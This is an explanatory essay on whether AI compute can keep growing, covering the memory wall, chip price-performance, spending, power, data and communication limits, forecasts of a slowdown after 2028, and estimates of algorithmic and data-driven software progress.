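In Dettmers's example, the chip waits for main memory during 200 of the 235 remaining cycles. Even an infinitely fast Tensor Core would save only one cycle. Engineers call this the memory wall. Constantin reports that over twenty years the peak speed of arithmetic grew about 90,000-fold, while the rate at which ordinary memory chips deliver data grew only 30-fold.

Dettmers attributes the limit on chip performance to the distance signals must travel to and from memory. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but a large memory necessarily covers a larger area, so signals have further to travel. For example, a processor's small and large caches use the same technology, yet the large ones are much slower. Memory already takes up most of a modern chip's area. Dettmers argues that designers could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations per second, but no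 memory could supply data fast enough to make that speed useful.

How much memory speed limits a chip depends on how often the chip can reuse each number it fetches. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, and runs on a chip that can read 8 trillion bytes and do 5,000 trillion operations per second. To produce one token, the chip must read all the parameters, which takes 12.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic, about two operations per parameter, takes 0.04 milliseconds. If the chip serves one user, its arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time. If it processes about 300 users' requests together, it can use each parameter 300 times per read, and the reading and arithmetic take roughly the same time. Training processes huge numbers of tokens together, so memory speed generally limits training less than inference.

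Stacked memory has raised the limit that memory places on chip performance. In high-bandwidth memory (HBM), manufacturers stack memory dies and place them right beside the processor, with far more connections than an ordinary memory chip has. In 2023, Constantin put the price of the most advanced HBM at $120 per gigabyte, compared with about $3 for ordinary memory. Heat limits the height of the stack, because warm memory loses its data faster and refreshing the data produces more heat.

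### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated the price-performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It covered 24 types of chip and computed

$$\text{performance per dollar}=\frac{\sum_i \text{performance}_i\times\text{units}_i}{\sum_i \text{price}_i\times\text{units}_i}$$

where $i$ runs over the types and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 16,000 trillion. If it can also do 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations, its score is exactly the same, so a shorter format earns credit only if it more than makes up for its shortness in speed.

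By this measure, performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. At 49 percent a year, it doubles every 1.7 years.

The growth was about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 percent as buyers switched to Blackwell chips, which made up almost four fifths of spending by the end of 2025. The trend therefore reflects little more than one change of chip generation. The interval is based on the scatter among twelve quarters, so it doesn't account for the chance that the next generation disappoints. A longer comparison gives some support to the trend. NVIDIA's GB300, a Blackwell chip that entered Epoch's sales data in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years, that is also growth of about 49 percent a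 year.

The two chips' published specifications help explain the improvement. The GB300 has 208 billion transistors, compared with about 15 billion in the P100, and it exchanges 8 trillion bytes per second with its memory, compared with about 0.7 trillion for the P100.

| From P100 to GB300 | Growth per chip | Growth per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Peak performance, as Epoch AI measures it | about 200-fold | about 37-fold |
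| Transistors | about 14-fold | about 2.5-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | about 11-fold | about 2-fold |

If transistors per dollar had doubled every two years, they would have increased about 23-fold over the same nine years, so Moore's law in its original, economic form did not hold for these buyers. (The prices include memory and NVIDIA's profit, so they are not a clean measure of what a transistor costs to make.) But each transistor did about 15 times as much arithmetic, mostly because of matrix units, and that more than made up for the shortfall.

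Epoch's figures use the peak performance listed on each chip's specification sheet. They leave out the servers and networks around the chips, and real programs may achieve much less than the peak. The figures also depend on sellers' profit margins. Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the price-performance of NVIDIA's GB300, largely because Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay. If competition cut NVIDIA's margins, price-performance would rise without any technical progress.

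### Did GPUs peak in 2018?

Dettmers's December 2025 claim that price-performance peaked around 2018 seems hard to reconcile with these numbers. Dettmers would reply that the later gains came from a few features that can each be added only once: 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores, stacked memory, hardware that fetches data in the background, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. Dettmers's research on number formats, which chipmakers have adopted, suggests that the list ends there. Four bits can be halved only twice before reaching a single bit, and Dettmers expects any further change of format to trade memory against speed.

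Epoch's measure allows a partial test, because it mostly ignores shorter number formats. The comparison with the P100 is too generous, since that chip predates Tensor Cores. The A100 of 2020 is a fairer starting point because it already had Tensor Cores and stacked memory. It scores about 0.64 on Epoch's scale, where the H100 at its 2025 price scores 1 and the GB200, the first Blackwell chip in the data, scores 1.76. The GB200's speed doubles from 16-bit to 8-bit and again from 8-bit to 4-bit, so the format makes no difference to its score. Buyers in late 2024 therefore got about 2.7 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar as the A100 had offered, and none of the features on Dettmers's list explains the gain. That is roughly 25 percent a year, which is only half of Epoch's headline rate but far more than if chips had peaked in 2018.

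Some of the GB300's lead may come from its shorter 4-bit format. NVIDIA lists the peak 4-bit speed of Blackwell hardware as three times its 8-bit speed. Halving the bits and tripling the speed raises Epoch's score by half, so the format may account for up to that much of the lead. Removing all of it would reduce the 37-fold gain since 2016 to about 25-fold.

Dettmers has a much better case on memory. The table shows that memory bandwidth per dollar has only about doubled since 2016. Using 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers fits four times as many numbers in each byte moved, but developers can make that gain only once. Dettmers's claim that "GPUs no longer improve" is exaggerated but has a basis in fact for work that spends most of its time waiting for memory, such as answering one user at a time.

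Dan Fu, who leads work on kernels (the low-level programs that run on GPUs) at the cloud company Together AI, replied to Dettmers's essay a week later. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), state-of-the-art training runs often achieve only about 20 percent of the arithmetic their chips could do at full speed, and inference often achieves less than 10 percent. Fu thinks that better software, designed together with the hardware, could deliver the next tenfold improvement. He also argues that we can learn little about the newest chips from existing models, because developers trained those models on older chips.

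Raising utilisation from 20 to 60 percent would triple the useful output of every chip already installed. But Dettmers points out that chips are idle largely because memory and networks can't deliver data quickly enough, and even perfect utilisation would give only a one-time fivefold gain. To reach a tenfold gain, Fu also relies on other improvements, such as 4-bit training. Both men describe a finite reserve of improvements, but they disagree about its size and how soon developers will use it up. When they debated in January on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again stressed the limits imposed by moving data, and Fu the room left to improve software.

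Events have supported Fu's second point. Fu had described NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell systems as barely in use for training. Within nine months, by September 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a leading model trained on those systems, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

### "GPT-5 in 2040"

In 2023 Constantin considered what would happen if memory bandwidth were the real limit on training. The largest runs then took about six months, of which about 2.5 were spent moving data. If developers would accept at most a doubling of that time, and bandwidth kept growing 30-fold every twenty years (about 19 percent a year), training compute could grow only about 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. Constantin estimated that GPT-4 had needed 60 to 150 times as much compute as GPT-3, and wrote that a world with so little growth "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040".

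OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, fifteen years earlier than predicted. The name alone proves little, since OpenAI can call any model GPT-5, but *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress* quotes the AI safety educator Rob Miles, who called the model a reasonable improvement, basically in line with the earlier trend.

Constantin gave the date as one scenario in a forecast and listed several developments that could prove it wrong, including stacked memory and software that fetches data less often. One example of such software is FlashAttention, which tripled the training speed of the small model GPT-2. If such improvements eased the bottleneck tenfold, Constantin expected that compute could grow 100- to 1,000-fold by 2030.

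The calculation also relied on a weak assumption, stated in a footnote, that the batch size would stay the same. The batch size is the amount of text a model processes between adjustments of its parameters. If it is fixed, ten times the text requires ten times as many adjustments, each with its own round of reading from and writing to memory. Developers have instead used larger batches for larger models and spread each batch over more chips. Each added chip has its own memory, so the total memory bandwidth grows with the number of chips even if no single chip gets faster. This can't go on forever, because the model learns less per token from very large batches and the chips have to exchange their results. But it has allowed the largest training runs to go well past the threefold bound.

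Dettmers's estimate of "one, maybe two more years of scaling" is based on much the same bottleneck and the rising cost of buying more chips. The second of those years ends in December 2027.

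## How long can the computing power used for AI keep growing?

Dettmers's deadline depends as much on spending as on chips. Most of the growth in training compute comes from developers spending more, so compute could keep growing even if chips stopped improving, but its growth would slow sharply if spending levelled off. The present pace looks feasible until about 2028. Sustaining it much beyond 2030 would probably require developers to earn far more from AI than they do now.

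### Where the growth comes from

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. The cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49-fold. A developer's compute is its spending multiplied by the compute each dollar buys, so the growth rates multiply too:

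$$3.5\times 1.49\approx 5.2$$

This is close to the measured rate of 5. The match is partly luck, since the price-performance figure only goes back to 2023 and Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for compute is 4 to 6. But the calculation still shows how unequal the two contributions are.

| If this continued for four years | Growth per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 5-fold | 625-fold |
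| Chips frozen, spending still rising | 3.5-fold | about 150-fold |
| Spending frozen, chips still improving | 1.49-fold | about 5-fold |

If spending stopped growing, four years of better chips would give developers only as much growth in computing power as they now get in one year. A halt in investment growth would therefore slow AI far more than the end of Moore's law. The two aren't fully independent, because investors might lose interest if computing power per dollar stopped rising. Even so, step 3 of the sceptics' argument holds only if chips stop improving and spending also stops rising.

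Some of the extra money has paid for longer training runs rather than more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the length of the largest runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A developer planning a run longer than about nine months would do better to start later, with better chips and algorithms. If the trend continues, the largest runs will reach that length around May 2027, with an uncertainty range of August 2025 to September 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, the fivefold annual growth in training compute will fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster.

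### A rising share of the world's chips

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may just reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows twice as fast as the supply of chips, those runs must use a rising share of the chips. Part of the difference comes from longer runs, which use the same chips for more months. To make up the rest, the largest run's share of the world's AI computing power at any one time has to grow about 1.4-fold a year, or fourfold in four years.

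The leading AI developers still have room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute had less than half between them. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that the top two start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five.

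After that, the leaders can grow only as fast as the whole industry. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year to keep compute growing fourfold. Two years of such growth would take it from $1 trillion to more than $7 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically.

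### Finance

The largest training runs cost about $500 million in compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), and the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. At 3.5-fold growth a year, the cost of the largest runs would rise from $500 million to $75 billion in four years.

So far investors have been willing to lend against revenue that doesn't exist yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. A company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion of this, buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, has promised to cover most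 of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and carries 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing power.

Anthropic is a favourable case, however, because its revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in June 2026 the companies that own most of the buildings, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, were on course to invest more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Further growth therefore depends on reserves and outside money. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI chips, called capital the primary bottleneck, ahead of compute. It cited an estimate by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of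 capacity can cost $50 billion. Lenders can evidently supply tens of billions of dollars to a fast-growing company, but whether they would supply trillions depends on what AI earns in the meantime.

### Power and grid connections

The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record power capacity has doubled every ten months. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more work per watt. If chips stopped becoming more efficient, a developer keeping up with the current computing trend would, in four years, need about four times as much power as it would if efficiency kept improving.

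Bengio and colleagues expect the largest runs of 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a similar projection that Epoch AI made in April 2025. The leading system of June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. No existing industrial site uses that much. Developers could spread a run over several sites, and Bengio and colleagues think the power capacity and links between regions now being built in the United States can probably support runs of around 10 gigawatts. They therefore don't expect energy to stop the growth before 2030.

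Local delays are a more immediate problem. A site that already has permits and a large grid connection is worth much more than one without them, and Anthropic's building programme uses five sites to get 1.43 gigawatts. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which means that much of the capacity due by the end of 2028 must already be under construction.

### Packaging and memory

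An AI chip needs processor dies from the most advanced production lines, high-bandwidth memory, and special packaging to join the two. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's supply of this packaging and memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor dies.

Packaging was the main limit on AI chip production until early 2025, when TSMC began to catch up with demand. Memory then became the tightest constraint. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three major memory suppliers have effectively sold out and the shortage will probably last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent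 in late 2025.

Processor dies are likely to become scarcer next. AI companies can outbid the makers of phones and PCs for them, but going from 12 percent of the supply to all of it would give only a one-time, eightfold increase. Further growth needs new factories, which take three to five years to build. Bengio and colleagues still judge that, if investment continues, chip production could support a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, ten times what the present trend requires.

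### Training data

More compute is most useful with more data. Suppose that the best results come from training on $r$ tokens for each parameter the model uses. Training compute $C$ is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens $D$, which gives

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{rC}{6}}$$

Vladimir Nesov applies this reasoning in *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which saves compute but raises $r$. Nesov estimates $r$ at about 240 for a model that uses one parameter in 32. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, feasible in 2026, would then need 400 trillion tokens, and a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion.

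The developers of two open models, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, reported training them on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. A 2023 experiment found that repeating a text about five times is nearly as good as having five times as much new text, and that up to 15 repetitions still help somewhat. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would supply half of what the smaller run needs. One commenter on the post doubts that even this would work, because the experiment used much smaller collections of text, and very large ones may already contain the same ideas in many different wordings.

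Running short of text would make each extra unit of compute less useful, though it wouldn't stop compute from growing. Developers can also train models on video, or on problems in mathematics and programming where a computer can check the answers. Nesov doubted in 2025 that training on such problems creates new abilities. In one set of tests, the original model did better than the specially trained one when both had enough attempts, somewhere between 8 and 400, which suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Results since then have been more encouraging. On an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first models trained this way appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

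### Communication delay

The time chips take to exchange results during a training run sets a limit that more spending can't remove. A model learns in steps, and each step has to finish before the next can begin. Each step also has a minimum duration, because signals have to pass through every layer of the model and between chips. If a run needs a million steps and each takes at least ten seconds, the run will last at least 115 days, however many chips the developer adds.

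*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) calculates that, with H100-generation chips and methods, training runs become less efficient above 10²⁸ FLOP and infeasible above 10³¹ FLOP. The largest run with a published estimate, Grok 4 in 2025, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The lower limit is only 20 times that amount, so developers could reach it in 2027, while the higher limit is 20,000 times that amount. Faster connections between chips, models with fewer layers, or training methods that work well with larger batches would raise both limits.

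### How much room is left

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before power and other limits constrain them, probably well within a decade. Its main source is a 2024 Epoch AI study of power, chip production, data and communication delay, which found that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030.

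The word "another" overstates the growth that remains, because the 10,000-fold increase starts from GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to The Decoder's summary of the study. Grok 4 had already used 25 times as much, which left a factor of 400 from mid-2025, or less than four years of fivefold annual growth. Later models may have reduced that further.

Bengio and colleagues give a lower figure. They report forecasts that supplies of energy, chips and data would allow a 125-fold increase in training compute by 2030, which is three years of growth at the present rate. They also calculate that compute would increase about 3,000-fold, or five years' worth, if the trend continued until 2030. All these estimates describe what industry could physically build if somebody paid for it.

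### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Nesov argues that nobody will pay for it much longer unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on a system of about 24,000 chips. The system planned for 2026 at Abilene, Texas, would have about 160 times the computing power, which is growth of 3.55-fold a year. It would cost $22 billion to $28 billion to build, compared with $4 billion to $5 billion for the leading systems of 2024. If costs kept rising at that rate, a 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which Nesov finds barely plausible, and a 2030 system $770 billion. (These are the costs of building the whole system, which can train many models. The $500 million figure is for a single run.)

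Once budgets stop rising, computing power can grow only as fast as price-performance improves, which Nesov estimates at about 1.4-fold a year. The computing power of the leading system would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase at the slower rate would take 22 years, until about 2050. Epoch AI's newer rate of 1.49-fold a year shortens this to 19 years, which is still much longer than the six years for the first increase.

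Nesov's forecast for 2026 has held up well. In June, Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach the equivalent of a million H100s by November, close to the 1.1 million that Nesov's figures imply. The 2028 forecast looks more doubtful. That system would equal 15 million H100s, while the largest site Epoch AI lists for the start of that year, Meta's Hyperion, would have the equivalent of 3.7 million. To build it, a developer would have to combine several sites or expand very quickly during 2028.

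One commenter on the post expects a milder slowdown, with growth of about 1.56-fold a year, because factories would keep expanding their output of AI chips and NVIDIA's profit margins would shrink. Nesov answers that eliminating the margins would save less than three of the 22 years. The more important assumption is that AI will fail to earn enough to justify the next system, since the 22 years start only if that happens. Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold in five months in early 2026, and a company growing that fast can justify a lot of spending.

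### What a slowdown would look like

Computing power would keep growing even if spending on it stopped rising. If an industry's stock of computing power tripled in one year, and annual spending then stayed flat while chips improved 1.49-fold a year, the stock would still roughly double the following year. The same money would buy almost one and a half times as much new capacity as before. Growth would then slow toward 1.49-fold a year. Developers would also keep finding better algorithms, though with fewer chips for experiments than if spending had kept rising.

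Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower growth in compute would affect AI's abilities. They use a measure called the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the time a human professional needs for software tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months while compute also grew exponentially. If algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

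By this rule and the figures in the table above, the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about nine if chips stopped improving, and to about 28 if spending stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and project that agents would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If agents must succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

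The evidence for the rule is fairly thin. In two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the time horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The projected delays also depend on the assumption that researchers, human or AI, can't speed up algorithmic progress without more compute. If they can, the delays would be shorter.

A slowdown in compute growth would show up first in chip orders and data-centre budgets, and only later in what AI can do, because developers need time to learn how to use the systems they have just built and algorithms keep improving for a while on existing chips. One commenter replying to Nesov estimates that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, AI progress won't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. With the same lag, even if Dettmers were right and scaling ended in December 2027, AI would probably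 keep improving at close to its present pace until about 2030.

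## Would better algorithms carry AI forward if computing power stalled?

If computing power stopped growing, better algorithms and data would probably keep AI improving for some years, though at perhaps half the present pace or less. By most published estimates, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three to ten each year. But part of that gain appeared only because developers kept training larger models, and that part would end when compute stopped growing. Developers could still improve their data, train models by trial and feedback, and let them reason for longer on the chips they already have.

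### Measuring software progress

Researchers measure software progress by choosing a level of capability, such as a test score, and tracking how much training compute developers need to reach it. If reaching a given score took 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and 10²³ FLOP in 2024, software improved tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

Two methods can also be compared directly by their compute-equivalent gain, $f(C)$. If the old method reaches some loss with compute $C$, the new method reaches the same loss with $C/f(C)$. For example, if $f(C)$ is 4, the new method needs 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP to match the old one at 10²⁴ FLOP.

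Researchers have usually assumed that $f$ is the same at every scale. If so, software progress consists of new improvements, and developers could keep finding them after compute stopped growing. But if $f$ rises with $C$, software can seem to improve every year only because developers are using an old idea in larger training runs.

Large training runs are too expensive to repeat with outdated methods, so most estimates of algorithmic progress come from published models. Researchers collect each model's release date, test scores and training compute, then infer how much of the improvement came from better algorithms. The data are poor because leading developers often keep their compute secret and tests soon become so easy that new models get similar scores.

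### From threefold to tenfold a year

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

The 2024 study assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers choose how much data and compute to use partly according to how good their methods are, which could bias the study's estimate of progress in either direction. One comparison suggests that the estimate is much too high. In controlled experiments, the exponent that relates loss to the amount of training data is about 0.37, but the 2024 study estimated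 it at about 0.04. The study divides the yearly improvement by this exponent to get the rate of progress, so an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Correcting for that would reduce a near-tripling each year to annual growth of about 12 percent. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round the problem of short-lived tests by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They could then compare models that had never taken the same test. They wrote a model's capability $S$ as

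$$S = k\ln F + b$$

where $F$ is its training compute, $k$ measures how much extra compute helps, and $b$ is the quality of its software. In three families of Meta's Llama models, $k$ averaged 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year. The answer depends heavily on $k$. One Llama family alone gives fourfold and another twentyfold, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no progress to 50-fold. The formula also assumes that better software never changes $k$, which rules out improvements that help large models more than small ones.

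Software also makes finished models cheaper to run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. To separate software from business decisions, they looked at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep profit margins thin. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they found that prices for these models still fell about threefold a year. The data cover only a few tests and a short period, and the researchers had too few open models to estimate a trend for programming. These prices also don't measure how much compute a developer would need to train the next leading model.

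Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who was first author on the 2024 and *Rosetta Stone* studies, reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess is that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. The estimate includes gains from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Ho says the guess might change from one day to the next.

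If efficiency improves tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho suggests that better data explains part of the difference, and that some improvements help more at larger scales.

### Two improvements that grew with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain through ablation experiments. They took a small, 3.6-million-parameter transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

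Most of the gains were small. A newer way of rescaling signals inside the network improved efficiency by 87 percent, a newer procedure for adjusting the parameters by 67 percent, and a better way of marking word positions by 44 percent. A new activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) improved it by 17 percent, and different schedules for the size of the parameter adjustments by less than 5 percent.

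All the changes together, including the transformer design, made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold improvement. An old component may do worse in a modern network than it did among other old components, which would make its replacement look more valuable than it was. The total stayed below 100-fold even after including other research's estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

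Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They took the lowest possible loss to be 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above that minimum, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it.

The fitted scaling laws explain why the gap widened. The distance from the floor shrinks in proportion to $C^{-0.093}$ for the transformer and $C^{-0.067}$ for the LSTM. Going from 3.4 to 2.5 therefore takes

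$$\left(\frac{3.4}{2.5}\right)^{1/0.093}\approx 27 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\frac{3.4}{2.5}\right)^{1/0.067}\approx 98$$

times as much compute, respectively. The transformer's advantage grows by the ratio of the two, about 3.6. This makes the transformer a scale-dependent improvement, one whose efficiency gain grows with the compute used.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other such improvement. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on more parameters and little on more text. Researchers at Google DeepMind corrected this in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, showing that parameters and text should grow together. The old advice wasted little compute on small models but more and more as models grew.

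Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers was worth 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, which makes about 3,360-fold in all. Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be compared in logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 352+\ln 3.7}{\ln 3360}=\frac{5.86+1.31}{8.12}\approx 0.88$$

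So two changes account for 88 percent of the gain. The remaining 2.6-fold gain works out to about 9 percent a year from 2012 to 2023.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, illustrates why this matters with a hypothetical. If developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models, the usual methods would still show software progress every year, even though nobody had improved the software, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of a present-day design grows about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

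### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest models in these experiments took roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate. Over that range, a small error in an exponent produces a large error in the estimated gain. When they made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it, but nobody has tested whether the LSTM's curve stays straight up to that much compute. Gundlach and colleagues also don't know which developers followed the 2020 advice. Their central figure is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate.

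They may even have underestimated the role of scale. They assumed that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, give a constant twofold gain. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), one study estimates a sevenfold gain for runs of 10²² FLOP and another a 20-fold gain for runs of 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both studies the gain grows with compute.

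The experiments' omissions matter more for the question of a stall. The experiments include no methods developed after 2023, and they don't test better data or post-training, on which developers have since spent a great deal of money and effort.

### Better data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) directly compared the gains from newer training text with those from newer recipes for building a model. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe and a public collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and gave them ten fairly easy tests. Going from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved efficiency 12-fold, while the newer recipe improved it 3.7-fold. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the 2025 collection, a program trained to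 recognise useful text had filtered a far larger part of the web.

The gains from the new recipe and the new text overlap. Together they raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, much less than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. Still, these runs are some of the most direct evidence about how AI would progress if computing power stalled, because they compare methods at a fixed amount of compute.

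The result may not carry over to large models. A small model has little spare capacity, so it gains a lot from careful selection, whereas a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier collection. Filtering also has a limit, because most of these collections come from the same archive of web pages. Patel and Han didn't test text written by experts or generated by AI, which might extend the supply. They also point out that their measure misses another benefit of better recipes, many of which kept very large training runs from breaking down.

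Developers can use a stronger model to generate training material for a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first. Distillation makes existing abilities cheaper, including dangerous ones, but doesn't necessarily improve the best models. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason for the falling cost of inference that *The Price of Progress* measured.

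### What the gains consist of

Byrnes divides software progress into five kinds:

- **Changes to the learning algorithm.** Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes thinks these have probably given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.
- **Longer inputs.** New designs let models handle much longer documents without running out of memory. Byrnes considers this important but can't put a number on it.
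- **Tuning to the hardware.** Engineers can make a first version of a program many times faster, but no chip can run above its full speed.
- **Better data**, including distillation.
- **New kinds of training and use**, such as learning from human ratings, reasoning at length before answering, and working with images or tools. These let models do new things, so a saving in compute describes them badly.

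Hardware tuning is easy to count twice. Suppose a developer adds chips, and its training runs drop from 60 to 40 percent of the chips' peak speed. Engineers then get them back to 60 percent. If the developer reports this as a 1.5-fold gain in software, and a forecaster also counts the new chips at the usual 60 percent, both figures include the same improvement. Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did something like this when he guessed in 2025 that software improves about fourfold a year. Byrnes has never trained a language model and admits that Amodei knows far more about it.

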